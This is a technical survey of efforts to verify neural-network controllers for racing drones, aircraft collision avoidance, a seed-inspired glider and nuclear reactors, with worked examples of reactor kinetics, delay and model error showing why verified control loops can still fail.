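The Delft team made its controllers robust by varying about 30 parameters of the simulated drone during training, including motor strength and drag, by up to about 50% from their nominal values. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30%, and the drone still finished. Like any tests, these flights don't establish a limit within which the controller always works.

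The crash record leaves much uncertain. In simulation, every network completed about 90% of its runs under 30% variation, but real crash rates differed between networks, partly because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based state estimate. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 real flights, and most of the failures were due to development or hardware problems. The flights lasted about 23 seconds each, or roughly 15 minutes in total.

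The network that won the time trial completed five of seven flights. Both crashes happened because hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which corrupted the state estimate. The team then replaced the overloaded readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded. A proof that assumed an accurate state would not have revealed this fault. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their control network treats the state estimate as perfect.

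Autonomous drones did less well against people the following January. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that the pilot Minchan Kim beat the drone of TII Racing, another Abu Dhabi team, five heats to four after the drone clipped a gate. The same drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). A TII researcher said unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and disturbance from a nearby drone can make TII's lose control. In one race between four autonomous drones, two clipped gates almost immediately and a third flew off course.

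None of these racing results came with a proof of safety or stability. *On Your Own* (2025), about another professional-level racing drone, lists ensuring safety among the field's open questions. The size of the network is not the main obstacle, as a comparison with the quadrotor benchmark from ARCH-COMP shows:

| | Delft racing drone, fastest run | Quadrotor benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Three of 64 neurons | Three of 64 neurons |
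| Commands per second | 500 | 10 |
| Length of run | 16.56 s, about 8,300 commands | 5 s, 50 commands |
| Plant parameters | Varied by 15% to 50% in training | Fixed |
| State given to the controller | Estimated from camera and motion sensors | Exact |
| Evidence | Simulations and flights | Proof for a whole set of starts |

A proof for the racing drone would have to cover over 160 times as many commands and account for uncertainty in the drone's parameters and state. The stability proof for the planar quadrotor also left out wind, and MIT lists strong gusts as future work.

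### Collision avoidance: one network, then the whole encounter

Collision avoidance is easier to verify because the controller acts only once a second and has few commands to choose from. ACAS Xu can command an unmanned aircraft to carry on, or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous command and a range of times until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), its relative heading, and both speeds.

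The simplest properties concern a single decision by one network. For example, an engineer might require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. The best verifiers can now prove or disprove every standard ACAS Xu property of this type. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues distinguish checking such properties from verifying the whole system, which also requires accounting for how the aircraft move. An aircraft may run out of room to turn even if each instruction was reasonable when the network gave it.

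Clavière and colleagues analyzed whole encounters between a drone and an intruder. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second, while the drone flies at 700 feet per second. Both keep a constant speed and stay at the same altitude. The drone must keep the intruder more than 500 feet away until the intruder leaves sensor range. They divided the possible starting conditions into 198,764 boxes and split the difficult ones up to twice more. After about 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting conditions. The figure was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere.

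Some of the remaining 9.7% must be truly unsafe. In a head-on encounter, the aircraft approach each other at 1,300 feet per second and pass after about six seconds. The first instruction takes effect after one second. Even if it is the strongest turn, the drone moves only about 490 feet sideways before the aircraft pass, which leaves it just inside the forbidden circle. Even with a better verifier or better networks, the verified share could not reach 100% in this model unless the drone could detect other aircraft from farther away or turn faster.

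Puthumanaillam and colleagues built their analysis from two existing tools. One finds every instruction the network might give over a set of states, and the other predicts how the aircraft would move under each instruction. The second tool estimates from simulated runs how quickly nearby trajectories separate, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

### VerticalCAS in 2026

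VerticalCAS is a related system that gives pilots climb and descent instructions. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous instruction. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two lose horizontal separation.

In the benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is already descending toward it. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. The system being controlled includes the pilot, who may, for example, accelerate upward at between a quarter and a third of gravitational acceleration when told not to descend. Because following every combination of the pilot's choices takes a lot of computation, the tools tested two fixed strategies. In one, the pilot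 always picks the middle acceleration, and in the other, the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

The benchmark's equations are simple enough to check by hand. The table shows how small the vertical gap becomes from the closest starting gap, 129 feet, if the network orders the pilot to stop descending at once and the pilot keeps a constant acceleration until the descent stops.

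| Initial descent, feet per second | Smallest gap at g/4 | Smallest gap at 7g/24 (middle) | Smallest gap at g/3 | Tools' result, worst choice | Tools' result, middle choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 106 ft | 109 ft | 111 ft | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | 98 ft | 103 ft | 105 ft | Falsified | Verified |
| 25.5 | 89 ft | 95 ft | 99 ft | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | 79 ft | 86 ft | 92 ft | Falsified | Falsified |

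CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases and took less than half a second for each. JuliaReach tested only the middle choice and got the same four answers.

The hand calculation helps explain the failures. At a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on how firmly the pilot pulls up. At 25.5 feet per second or more, even the strongest pull-up in the benchmark is too weak from the nearest start, so retraining the networks would not help. A falsified result doesn't mean the aircraft would collide. They start 25 seconds before they would overlap horizontally, and the test covers only the first ten, so the pilot has another 15 seconds to climb.

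The verified results are also narrow. They cover a 4-foot range of altitudes but only two exact descent rates. They exclude a descent of 20 feet per second, for example, and pilots who respond differently from one second to the next.

### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues tried to verify a new drone design with existing tools, and their study shows what engineers can expect from such tools outside the competitions. The drone is a plate 7 centimetres long that weighs a third of a gram. It imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, which glides a long way on the wind. It has no motor and steers by moving its center of mass slightly forward or back. Swarms of such drones could monitor weather or pollution.

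The model has six state variables: two components of velocity, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, the horizontal position x₅ and the height x₆. Lift, drag and the point where they act depend on the angle at which the plate meets the air. The plate stalls near 14 degrees, where the model uses a smooth switching function to blend one set of formulas into another. The model is two-dimensional and leaves out turbulence.

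The drone has to follow a line that descends at 45 degrees, x₆ = −x₅. Kessler and colleagues first tuned a PID controller by hand, which calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. They recorded 24 commands in each of nine simulated flights and trained a network on these 216 examples. The network has 11 hidden neurons and issues a command every half second. It receives only the current state, so it can't reproduce the part of a PID command that depends on past errors.

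Ideally, they wanted to prove that after some time t* the drone always stays within a distance y* of the line, from any starting state:

|x₆(t) + x₅(t)| ≤ y* for all t ≥ t*

No glider could satisfy this requirement, taken literally, because some starting states are too far from the line to reach it by any fixed time. Limiting the starting states would fix that, but the tools still could not check the property, because Marabou cannot handle differential equations and CORA cannot handle unlimited time. Tools that can prove properties for unlimited time could not handle dynamics this complex. Kessler and colleagues therefore split the task into two weaker ones.

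**The network alone.** The first task was to show that the network always steers toward the line. They wrote several properties for Marabou to check over the full range of the training data:

1. If the drone is at least y* above the line, the network commands it to pitch down.
2. If the drone is at least y* below the line, the network commands it to pitch up.
3. If the drone is within y* of the line and its pitch is intermediate, the command is intermediate too.
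4. If the drone is just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the network commands it to pitch up.

For the first two, they looked for the smallest y* at which the proof succeeds. They compared the plain network with three others. They trained one by penalizing its response to the worst small change they found to each training input. They trained the other two by turning the desired properties into penalties, using two systems of logic, DL2 and Gödel logic.

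| Property | Plain network | Trained on worst-case inputs | Trained with DL2 | Trained with Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pitches down when above the line | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2: pitches up when below the line | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Property 3 failed and property 4 succeeded at every distance tried. Training clearly improved the result for property 1, but all these distances are too large to be useful. The drone's horizontal position in the training data never exceeds about 42 in the same units, so even the best result allows it to stray from the line by more than half the length of its glide.

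The largest values may mean even less than that. If no training flight went higher than 4.3, the top of the range Kessler and colleagues used in their second task, no state in the data range is more than 46 above the line. The plain network would pass property 1 at 46 only because there are no states left to check. The same effect seems to explain why four differently trained networks all have a value of 42 for property 2.

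Even a small y* would not have shown that the drone follows the line, because a controller can push in the right direction but too weakly. The controller in the running example does this when its slope is below 0.2.

The second task was to verify the whole control loop by showing that the drone is within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, or 40 commands. CORA proved this for the network trained on worst-case inputs. For the plain network, the set of possible states it computed extended beyond that limit. Kessler and colleagues caution that the difference may partly reflect how well each network had learned to imitate the PID controller.

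The proof covers only starts in which the height is between 1.43 and 4.29 and the other five state variables each have one exact value, so it excludes a drone released with a slight rotation. When the researchers gave more than one variable a range, the computed sets grew until the program crashed. Even when only the height varied, they had to split its range into pieces and advance in steps of 0.01 seconds, and some runs took over eight hours.

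Several of the problems came from the tools. CORA could not rescale the network's inputs, so the team had to build the rescaling into the network as extra layers. The work also needed three programming languages, because the specification tool, the training code and the plant model did not connect directly. Problems like these slow the work down, but they don't make the proof itself harder.

The sets grew because of the aerodynamics. CORA verified the quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds, although that drone has twice as many state variables as the glider and a larger network. The glider's equations contain far more nonlinear terms. CORA needs formulas for the equations' first and second derivatives, and for the full model these had more terms than MATLAB, which CORA runs on, can handle. Kessler and colleagues had to simplify the model by ignoring how rotation affects the angle of the airflow,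 so the proof applies to a slightly different glider. Calculating the derivatives numerically might avoid the huge formulas, but doing that for whole sets of states is difficult.

Neither explanation accounts for the large distances in the first task. Marabou's method is exact and involves no aerodynamics, so when a property fails at a smaller distance, some input in the allowed range does produce the wrong command. The network may have learned too little from 216 examples. It must also meet the specification for every combination of speed, pitch and position within the training ranges, including many that a gliding plate would never reach. Restricting the specification to states that occur in flight would require a reachable set, which was very difficult to compute with CORA.

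## Nuclear reactors: the physics, the learned controllers and what has been verified

Researchers have tested and verified learned reactor controllers much less than learned drone controllers. They have tested nearly all of the reactor controllers only in simulation, and proofs about these controllers appear to be very rare. Reactor physics determines what such a proof would have to show and makes the proof hard to compute.

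### The chain reaction and what controls it

Each fission in the fuel releases two or three neutrons, and some of these cause further fissions. The *multiplication factor* k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. Engineers usually work with the *reactivity*, ρ = (k − 1)/k. Power is steady at zero reactivity and rises when reactivity is positive. Useful values are small, so engineers express them in pcm, where 1 pcm is 0.00001.

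Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the reactivity. Many designs for microreactors, which are small enough to serve a remote site, use *control drums* instead. These are cylinders around the core with an absorber on one side, and turning the absorber toward the fuel also lowers the reactivity.

Temperature also changes reactivity. Park's *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control* models a small pressurized water reactor that loses 2.5 pcm for each degree the fuel warms and 20 pcm for each degree the water warms. If the rods add 100 pcm, a 5-degree rise in water temperature cancels it. The same feedback can raise power, because water that arrives 5 degrees colder adds 100 pcm without rod movement.

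Xenon acts much more slowly. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a very strong neutron absorber. At high power, neutrons destroy much of the xenon. When power drops, the iodine keeps decaying but fewer neutrons destroy the xenon, so the xenon builds up for hours and then decays with a half-life of about nine hours. To hold the lower power level, the controller has to add reactivity for several hours and then remove it.

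The control system moves rods or drums to follow demand, while the separate protection system has its own sensors and logic. If a neural controller gives a bad command, the protection system should therefore shut the reactor down, provided that it drops the rods in time. The rods take roughly a second or more to fall, so the command must not make power rise much faster than that.

### Delayed neutrons and the reactor period

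Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission. A small fraction, β, appear seconds later, when certain fission products (called *precursors*) decay. The *point-kinetics equations* describe how the two groups interact, treating the core as a single point:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) n − λC

Here n is the neutron population, which is proportional to power, and C is the amount of precursors. Λ is the average time between neutron generations, and λ is the precursors' decay constant. Suppose β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and Λ = 0.00002 seconds, and leave out temperature feedback. For constant ρ, power eventually grows like eˢᵗ, where s is the larger solution of

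s² + (λ + (β − ρ)/Λ) s − λρ/Λ = 0

The *reactor period* is 1/s, the time in which power grows by a factor of 2.7. For ρ = 0.001 the equation is s² + 275.08 s − 4 = 0, so s is 0.0145 per second and the period is about 69 seconds. For ρ = 0.0075 it is s² − 49.92 s − 30 = 0, so s is 50.5 per second and the period is about 0.02 seconds.

| Reactivity | Share of β | Period | Growth factor per second |
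|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15% | 69 s | 1.015 |
| 0.003 | 46% | 15 s | 1.07 |
| 0.005 | 77% | 3.8 s | 1.3 |
| 0.006 | 92% | 1.1 s | 2.5 |
| 0.0065 | 100% | 0.2 s | 160 |
| 0.0075 | 115% | 0.02 s | 9 × 10²¹ |

While reactivity is below β, the chain reaction can grow only as fast as delayed neutrons appear, but above β prompt neutrons alone are enough to make it grow. A reactivity of 0.0075 exceeds β by 0.001, and dividing the generation time by this excess gives the period of 0.02 seconds. In a real core, heating would limit the surge long before power grew by a factor of 10²¹, but a controller that acts once a second would be too slow to intervene. The running example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t)), grows by 20% per step when the controller does nothing. With one command a second, that corresponds to a reactivity of about 0.0045, or 70% of β.

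The value of β differs between reactors. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.00753 for a research reactor at Purdue University. A reactivity of 0.0075 would be just below β in that reactor, but it is well above β in the worked case.

When the delayed-neutron precursors are split into six groups, with decay constants from 0.013 to 2.9 per second, a reactivity of 0.001 gives a reactor period of about 55 seconds. Merging them into one group with the same average delay gives 72 seconds. A proof based on the one-group model would therefore assume that power rises more slowly than it does.

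### What a specification has to bound

Below β, the prompt neutrons settle within a fraction of a second, so their equation can be replaced by the balance (β − ρ)n = ΛλC. This is the *prompt-jump approximation*. Differentiating it and substituting the equation for C gives the relative rate at which power rises:

(1/n) dn/dt = (λρ + dρ/dt)/(β − ρ)

Both the reactivity and its rate of change appear in the numerator, and the denominator shrinks toward zero as ρ approaches β. A specification for a reactor controller therefore has to bound four quantities:

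- *Inserted reactivity* has to stay well below β, counting the contributions of temperature and xenon as well as the rods.
- *The rate of insertion* matters even when the total is small. In the worked case, a controller that wrongly adds 10 pcm a second makes power rise by 1.5% a second from the start. After 10 seconds power is up by 27%, and after 30 seconds it has quadrupled.
- *Power* needs its own limit, because slow growth can continue for a long time. With a period of 69 seconds, power doubles every 48 seconds.
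- *Temperature* is what damages fuel, and it can rise at constant power if cooling weakens. Fuel also keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

The first two limits depend on each other. Suppose power may rise by at most 5% a minute from full power. The formula then allows an insertion rate of 0.54 pcm a second when the reactivity is zero, or a constant reactivity of 6.7 pcm, but not both at once. Park lets a learned controller add up to 0.5 pcm a second. In this example, it could do so for only about a second before power rose too fast, although temperature feedback would allow somewhat longer. A verifier that checks each command against a fixed rate limit would miss the violation, because the permitted rate depends on the reactivity already in the core.

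### Learned controllers in simulation

*Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to set the angles of the control drums in a 4-megawatt microreactor. The reactor's 12 drums move in pairs, so the network chooses six angles. It has to bring the reactivity to zero while spreading power evenly over six sections of the core.

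Simulating the neutrons for every training step would have taken too long, so the researchers ran 750 detailed simulations, used the core's symmetry to multiply the data by 12, and trained other networks to predict the results. The better of two reinforcement-learning algorithms then brought the reactivity within 10 pcm of zero. The most heavily loaded section produced 0.2% more power than the average, within the limit of 2%.

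This was a planning task in which each training episode consisted of three decisions, one each for fresh, two-year-old and four-year-old fuel. In the worked case, a residual reactivity of 10 pcm would give a period of about 13 minutes, so the reactor would still need a feedback controller to hold its power steady. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) moved on to that problem in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, controlling drums in real time as demand changes.

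A network can also add a learned correction to a conventional controller's command instead of replacing the controller. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* (2025) tested this with faults in the learned signal. The system handled the loss of the signal well and a signal stuck at one value less well, but the PID controller kept the plant stable in both cases.

A stuck signal is worse because it acts as a constant error in the command, which holds the plant away from its operating point. The PID controller can remove this offset by responding to the accumulated error, but this takes time.

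*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* describes a language model with 360 million parameters that controls a simulated reactor by writing rod movements as text. The simulator carries out the movements and checks the power they produce. The final power was within 1% of the target in 6% of runs after training on 1,000 examples, and in 92% after training on 100,000. The larger training set also eliminated errors above 10% on the sampled scenarios. After adaptation, the model succeeded in over 94% of runs on a second simulator, based on point kinetics.

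The model proposes its movements once, for a single manoeuvre, and does not correct them as power changes. The tests also leave out sensor faults and abnormal conditions. Each training-set size had 2,000 test runs. If none of the runs at a given size has an error above 10%, this shows with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about one run in 670. The model is also far too large for current closed-loop verifiers.

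Park's controller comes closest to having a guarantee. The plant model represents a 160-megawatt reactor with 24 state variables. A conventional controller moves the rods, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the feedwater and steam systems. A separate network predicts the plant's behavior so the controller can compensate in advance for slow effects such as xenon. Finally, a filter based on a barrier function makes the smallest change to the combined command that will keep the plant within its limits.

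In simulations with 10% error in the plant model, the full system reduced the accumulated tracking error by about three quarters compared with the conventional controller alone. Park calls the filter's protection mathematically guaranteed, but the filter predicts each command's effect with the learned plant model, which has an average error of 2.1%. The barrier condition therefore holds for the network's predictions. Showing that it also holds for the plant would require a proven bound on the prediction error, which an average measured on test data does not provide.

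The reported results also raise doubts about whether the limits held. When demand stepped between 100% and 80%, the largest tracking error was 40.4%, compared with 16.2% for the conventional controller. If these are percentages of full power, the reactor went above 120% or below 60%. The filter was supposed to limit changes in power to 5% a minute. At that rate, power would take over four minutes to move that far outside the range of demand, and the error during those minutes alone would raise the root-mean-square error of the 50-minute run above 3%. Park reports 1.54%, so on that reading the limit cannot have held throughout.

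Park concluded that there were no safety violations, citing the fact that the margin before steam starts to insulate the fuel stayed well above its lower limit. The filter had no limit on power itself, and adding one would have been a simple way to rule out such an excursion.

One version of Park's controller would be easier to verify because it runs without a neural network, so an engineer could analyze it with much older methods. After training the network, Park condensed its policy into 18 parameters, six gains for each of three power ranges. This version's accumulated error was still 39% lower than the conventional controller's in the step test and 49% lower when demand changed gradually.

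### The PUR-1 test of July 2026

The most prominent test on a real reactor took place at Purdue University's PUR-1, the first reactor in the United States licensed to run with fully digital instrumentation and control. Its output is comparable to the power used by ten microwave ovens (Purdue University, *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, 2026).

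Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that a team adjusted a research reactor's power from Idaho through a cloud system in Virginia. The team began with an automatic control loop and then made it "further autonomous" with a reinforcement-learning model that ran inside simulation software. The system corrected small fluctuations in power without anyone on site moving a control rod.

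The system moved an auxiliary rod, while the reactor's own control system continued to operate its three control rods. According to Theos and colleagues, the auxiliary rod holds indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a separate motor moves it in and out of the reactor pool to make small changes in reactivity. Data from the reactor's instruments passes through a one-way link, so commands from outside cannot reach the main controls. The protection system could still shut the reactor down at any time.

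The public accounts do not establish that a neural network set the reactor's power. Idaho National Laboratory does not say what kind of model the reinforcement learning produced, and its release gives neither the model's design nor any performance figures. The model was probably a neural network, since most such models today are. Purdue's news release, published three days earlier, covers the reactor's digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the reactor and receives its measurements), AI monitoring and encrypted communication, but does not describe the remote test.

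In their August 2026 technical paper, Theos and colleagues list PID control, reinforcement learning and model predictive control as options for moving the auxiliary rod. Their plotted examples use PID and model predictive control.

Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, had described a different arrangement in March. Fixed rules first restrict the available actions. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then forecasts the effect of each remaining action but does not choose between them. Using these forecasts, the system excludes any action that would break a safety constraint, scores the others by fuzzy logic and chooses the best. No public source links this arrangement to the July test.

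A closed-loop proof would have to include the digital twin's prediction error and the delay from encrypted communication. Over a full operating cycle, the twin's predictions of power differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average, which Theos and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the assumed effect of rod movements and to errors that accumulate between the twin's component models. Encrypted communication takes about 0.39 seconds of the system's one-second cycle.

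A related demonstration linked Purdue with the University of New Mexico and used a simulated microreactor, according to *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026).

### What has been proved

The controllers above have been tested in simulations and, at PUR-1, in an experiment. A proof of stability or reachability for a neural controller of a fission reactor would be notable, but if one exists, it has not become a standard reference in the field. None of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition for control loops with neural controllers models a reactor.

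A paper on learned control may claim stability without proving it. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* notes that many studies of Lyapunov-based controllers tested only sampled states. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) outlines a microreactor system in which validated physics would determine whether a learned model's proposal is safe, but reactor control is still only planned.

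Since the 1990s, verification researchers have used a toy reactor model called the rod-reactor problem to test tools for systems that switch between modes. The model has two control rods, and its only physical variable is the core temperature T. With both rods out, dT/dt = T/10 − 50. When T reaches 550, the controller must insert one of the rods. The first changes the equation to dT/dt = T/10 − 56 and the second to dT/dt = T/10 − 60. The controller removes the rod when T falls to 510, and that rod is then unavailable for a fixed recovery time. Researchers use the tools to check whether a rod will always be available when T reaches 550.

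This problem can be solved by hand. Heating from 510 to 550 takes 10 ln 5, or 16.1 time units. Cooling back to 510 takes 16.1 units with the first rod and 5.9 with the second. If the controller alternates the rods, the first has 16.1 + 5.9 + 16.1 = 38.1 units to recover between uses and the second has 48.3. The reactor stays safe indefinitely if neither rod needs more than 38.1 units to recover.

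The problem tests whether a tool can handle continuous change together with discrete choices and timers, an ability that is also useful for verifying neural controllers that choose among a few commands. It is a very crude model of a reactor because it omits neutrons, including delayed ones, and its temperature rises faster as the core gets hotter, whereas most power reactors are designed to do the opposite.

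In a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device, magnetic forces must balance the pressure of the plasma. The Grad–Shafranov equation describes this equilibrium, and a trained network can approximate its solution quickly. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025), Rizqan, Hole and Gretton used the network verifier Marabou to check properties of such networks. They also found that Marabou and the training software sometimes computed different outputs for the same network, which matters for any proof about deployed code.

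These networks predict an equilibrium and do not command the magnets. Verifying one is an input–output problem, like checking a single ACAS Xu decision.

### Fast neutrons, slow xenon and long proofs

Reactor dynamics combine very fast and very slow changes, a property engineers call *stiffness*. In the worked case with ρ = 0.001, the prompt neutrons settle at a rate of 275 per second, while power grows at 0.0145 per second, about 19,000 times more slowly. A simple simulation method becomes unstable if its time steps are longer than about 7 milliseconds, so simulating a 24-hour demand cycle would take 12 million steps.

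When part of the system changes quickly, ordinary simulators avoid short steps by using methods that solve an equation at each step. Enclosures built from Taylor polynomials still need short steps, and each one can make the enclosure a little larger.

Park uses the prompt-jump approximation, which removes the fast variable and allows the plant model to advance in one-second steps. The approximation's growth rate is within 0.1% of the exact one at ρ = 0.001 but 4% too high at ρ = 0.006, and the formula divides by zero at ρ = β. A proof that uses the approximation must therefore account for its error and needs a separate proof that the reactivity stays well below β.

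Even without the fast variable, the number of commands makes verification difficult. A controller that issues one command a second issues 86,400 in 24 hours, over 170 times as many as in the cart-pole benchmark that most reachability tools failed to verify. A xenon transient can take two days to end, which would double the number of commands.

A Lyapunov proof does not depend on the length of the run, but xenon makes the proof difficult in another way. Xenon has a half-life of nine hours, so only about 2 parts in 100,000 decay each second. If most of the remaining deviation is in the xenon, a Lyapunov function may fall by only a few parts in 100,000 per control period. The verifier's bounds have to be tighter than that to show that the function falls at all.

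The point-kinetics equations multiply reactivity by power, and this nonlinear term makes linear bounds even looser. According to Park, the strength of the plant's response to a command varies by a factor of about ten between 30% and 100% power, so a bound that covers the full range will be loose over much of it.

One way round the slow variable is to treat xenon as an unknown disturbance that stays within a fixed range. The verifier then has to prove only that the fast loop works for every value in the range. In the running example this adds a term d:

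x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + d − f(x(t))

Suppose d can be anything between −0.06 and 0.06, and the controller is the two-ReLU network, whose command never exceeds 0.5. Without the disturbance, the loop recovers from any start below 2.5. With d at 0.06, x shrinks only if 1.2x + 0.06 − 0.5 is less than x, so x must be below 2.2. The disturbance uses up part of the controller's limited authority, just as xenon uses up part of the rods' range of movement.

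This proof is conservative because it lets d jump across its whole range in one period, which xenon cannot do. It also assumes that the range is correct. Because the amount of xenon depends on the power over roughly the previous day, the engineer needs a second proof, with much longer time steps, that the permitted power schedules keep the xenon within that range.

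## Why a verified loop can still fail on the real machine

Every closed-loop proof described so far establishes a conditional statement:

*If the plant obeys the model, the starting state lies in the stated set, and every disturbance stays within its stated bounds, then the property holds.*

If one of these conditions is false, the machine may still behave well, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it. Other conditions often go unstated. The machine's computer must calculate the function that the verifier analyzed, with the timing and measurement accuracy assumed in the model. The verifier must be free of errors that affect the result. The verified property must cover everything that could cause harm.

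### Errors in the plant model

In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t)), a controller with f(0) = 0 and a slope between 0.5 and 1.5 provably returns x to zero, because each period multiplies x by a factor between −0.3 and 0.7. If the plant's true growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.2, the range becomes 0.1 to 1.1 and the proof no longer applies. Many controllers that meet the slope condition would still work, but one with slope 0.5 lets x grow by 10% a period. A short test could miss this growth, because a deviation of 0.01 takes 25 periods to reach 0.1.

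With the right growth factor, the proof also covers disturbances: if they push x by up to 0.1 each period, x settles within 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, of zero. Engineers can deal with an uncertain growth factor in a similar way, by proving the property for a whole range of factors. The price is a weaker result:

| Growth factors covered | Guaranteed factor on the size of x each period | Lasting offset with disturbances of up to 0.1 |
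|---|---|---|
| 1.2 only | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.1 | No guarantee |

The disturbance bound matters even more when the actuator is limited. The two-ReLU network never outputs more than 0.5, and a constant push of more than 0.3 drives x away without limit, even if x starts at zero.

Another remedy is to keep the simple model and treat its errors as a disturbance. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) calls the simple version the nominal model and adds enough disturbance to it to cover the real system's behavior. The disturbance bound has to hold in every state the system can reach. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.6 and an engineer records data only while x is between −1 and 1, where the model's error is at most 0.4. If the error never exceeded 0.4, x would settle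 within 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. But the error at x = 1.33 is 0.53, so the bound doesn't hold throughout that range and can't guarantee that x stays there.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues applied the idea to a neural controller, replacing it with simple linear formulas plus an error range. A network verifier can check that the range is wide enough, because the network and the formulas are both mathematical objects. No program can do the same for a physical plant, because engineers have only measurements of it, and a finite number of measurements cannot rule out a larger error. Sometimes engineers already know that the model is wrong, as with the gliding drone, whose equations had to be simplified before the tool could handle them.

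### Delay and update rate

With the linear controller f(x) = 1.5x, the example becomes x(t+1) = −0.3 x(t), which settles within a few periods. If each command arrives one period late, the loop is

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 1.5 x(t−1)

Substituting x = zᵗ gives z² − 1.2z + 1.5 = 0. Both roots are complex with magnitude √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so x oscillates and its swings grow by about 22% each period. If the deviation x has been steady at 1, its next five values are −0.3, −1.86, −1.78, 0.65 and 3.45.

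The remedy is to include the delay in the model by adding x(t−1) as a second state variable. This doubles the number of variables in the example and rules out the more aggressive controllers. Any linear gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilizes the example without delay, but with one period of delay the gain has to be between 0.2 and 1. With a gain of 0.5, deviations still shrink by about 30% a period, almost as fast as without the delay.

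Real delays also vary from one command to the next. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) extends Lyapunov proofs to neural controllers that sample at irregular intervals. For these proofs, the engineer has to find a Lyapunov function with extra terms that depend on the time elapsed within each interval.

In one case from the 2026 competition for neural control loops, the result depends only on how often the controller updates its command. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving outward. Its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, showed that the property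 is false if the controller updates continuously, because a pendulum with the largest starting angle and speed is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

These verdicts are consistent because they concern different loops. Surprisingly, the faster controller fails. A likely reason is that a held command is based on an earlier, larger angle, so it pushes a little harder and the pendulum arrives slightly sooner. If an engineer verified the sample-and-hold loop and then installed a faster computer, the property might no longer hold, even with the same network weights.

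Neither verdict would apply to an ordinary pendulum, because the model has no friction and sets the acceleration of gravity to 1. If its units are metres and seconds, gravity on Earth is almost ten times as strong.

Faster updates usually improve control, but they make proofs harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite earlier work on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, in which raising the update rate shrank the set of states that the tools could prove safe. Approximation error builds up with each command, as it probably does in the cart-pole benchmark. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid this buildup by using linear formulas that treat the controller as continuous, but their analysis then has to account for the gap between the formulas and the network, which existing network verifiers had trouble checking.

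### Sensing

A controller acts on an estimate of the state, and a proof that assumes a perfect estimate may not apply when the estimate is wrong. Both crashes of the Delft racing drone's fastest network began when an overloaded accelerometer made the estimate wrong.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) includes the estimation error in the proof. The paper treats the sensor, estimator and controller as one system whose outside inputs are the error and any physical disturbance. Its program lays a grid over the state space and works backward in time from the failure states. At each grid point, it calculates the smallest safety margin that any sequence of errors could produce. A state is safe if that margin is positive.

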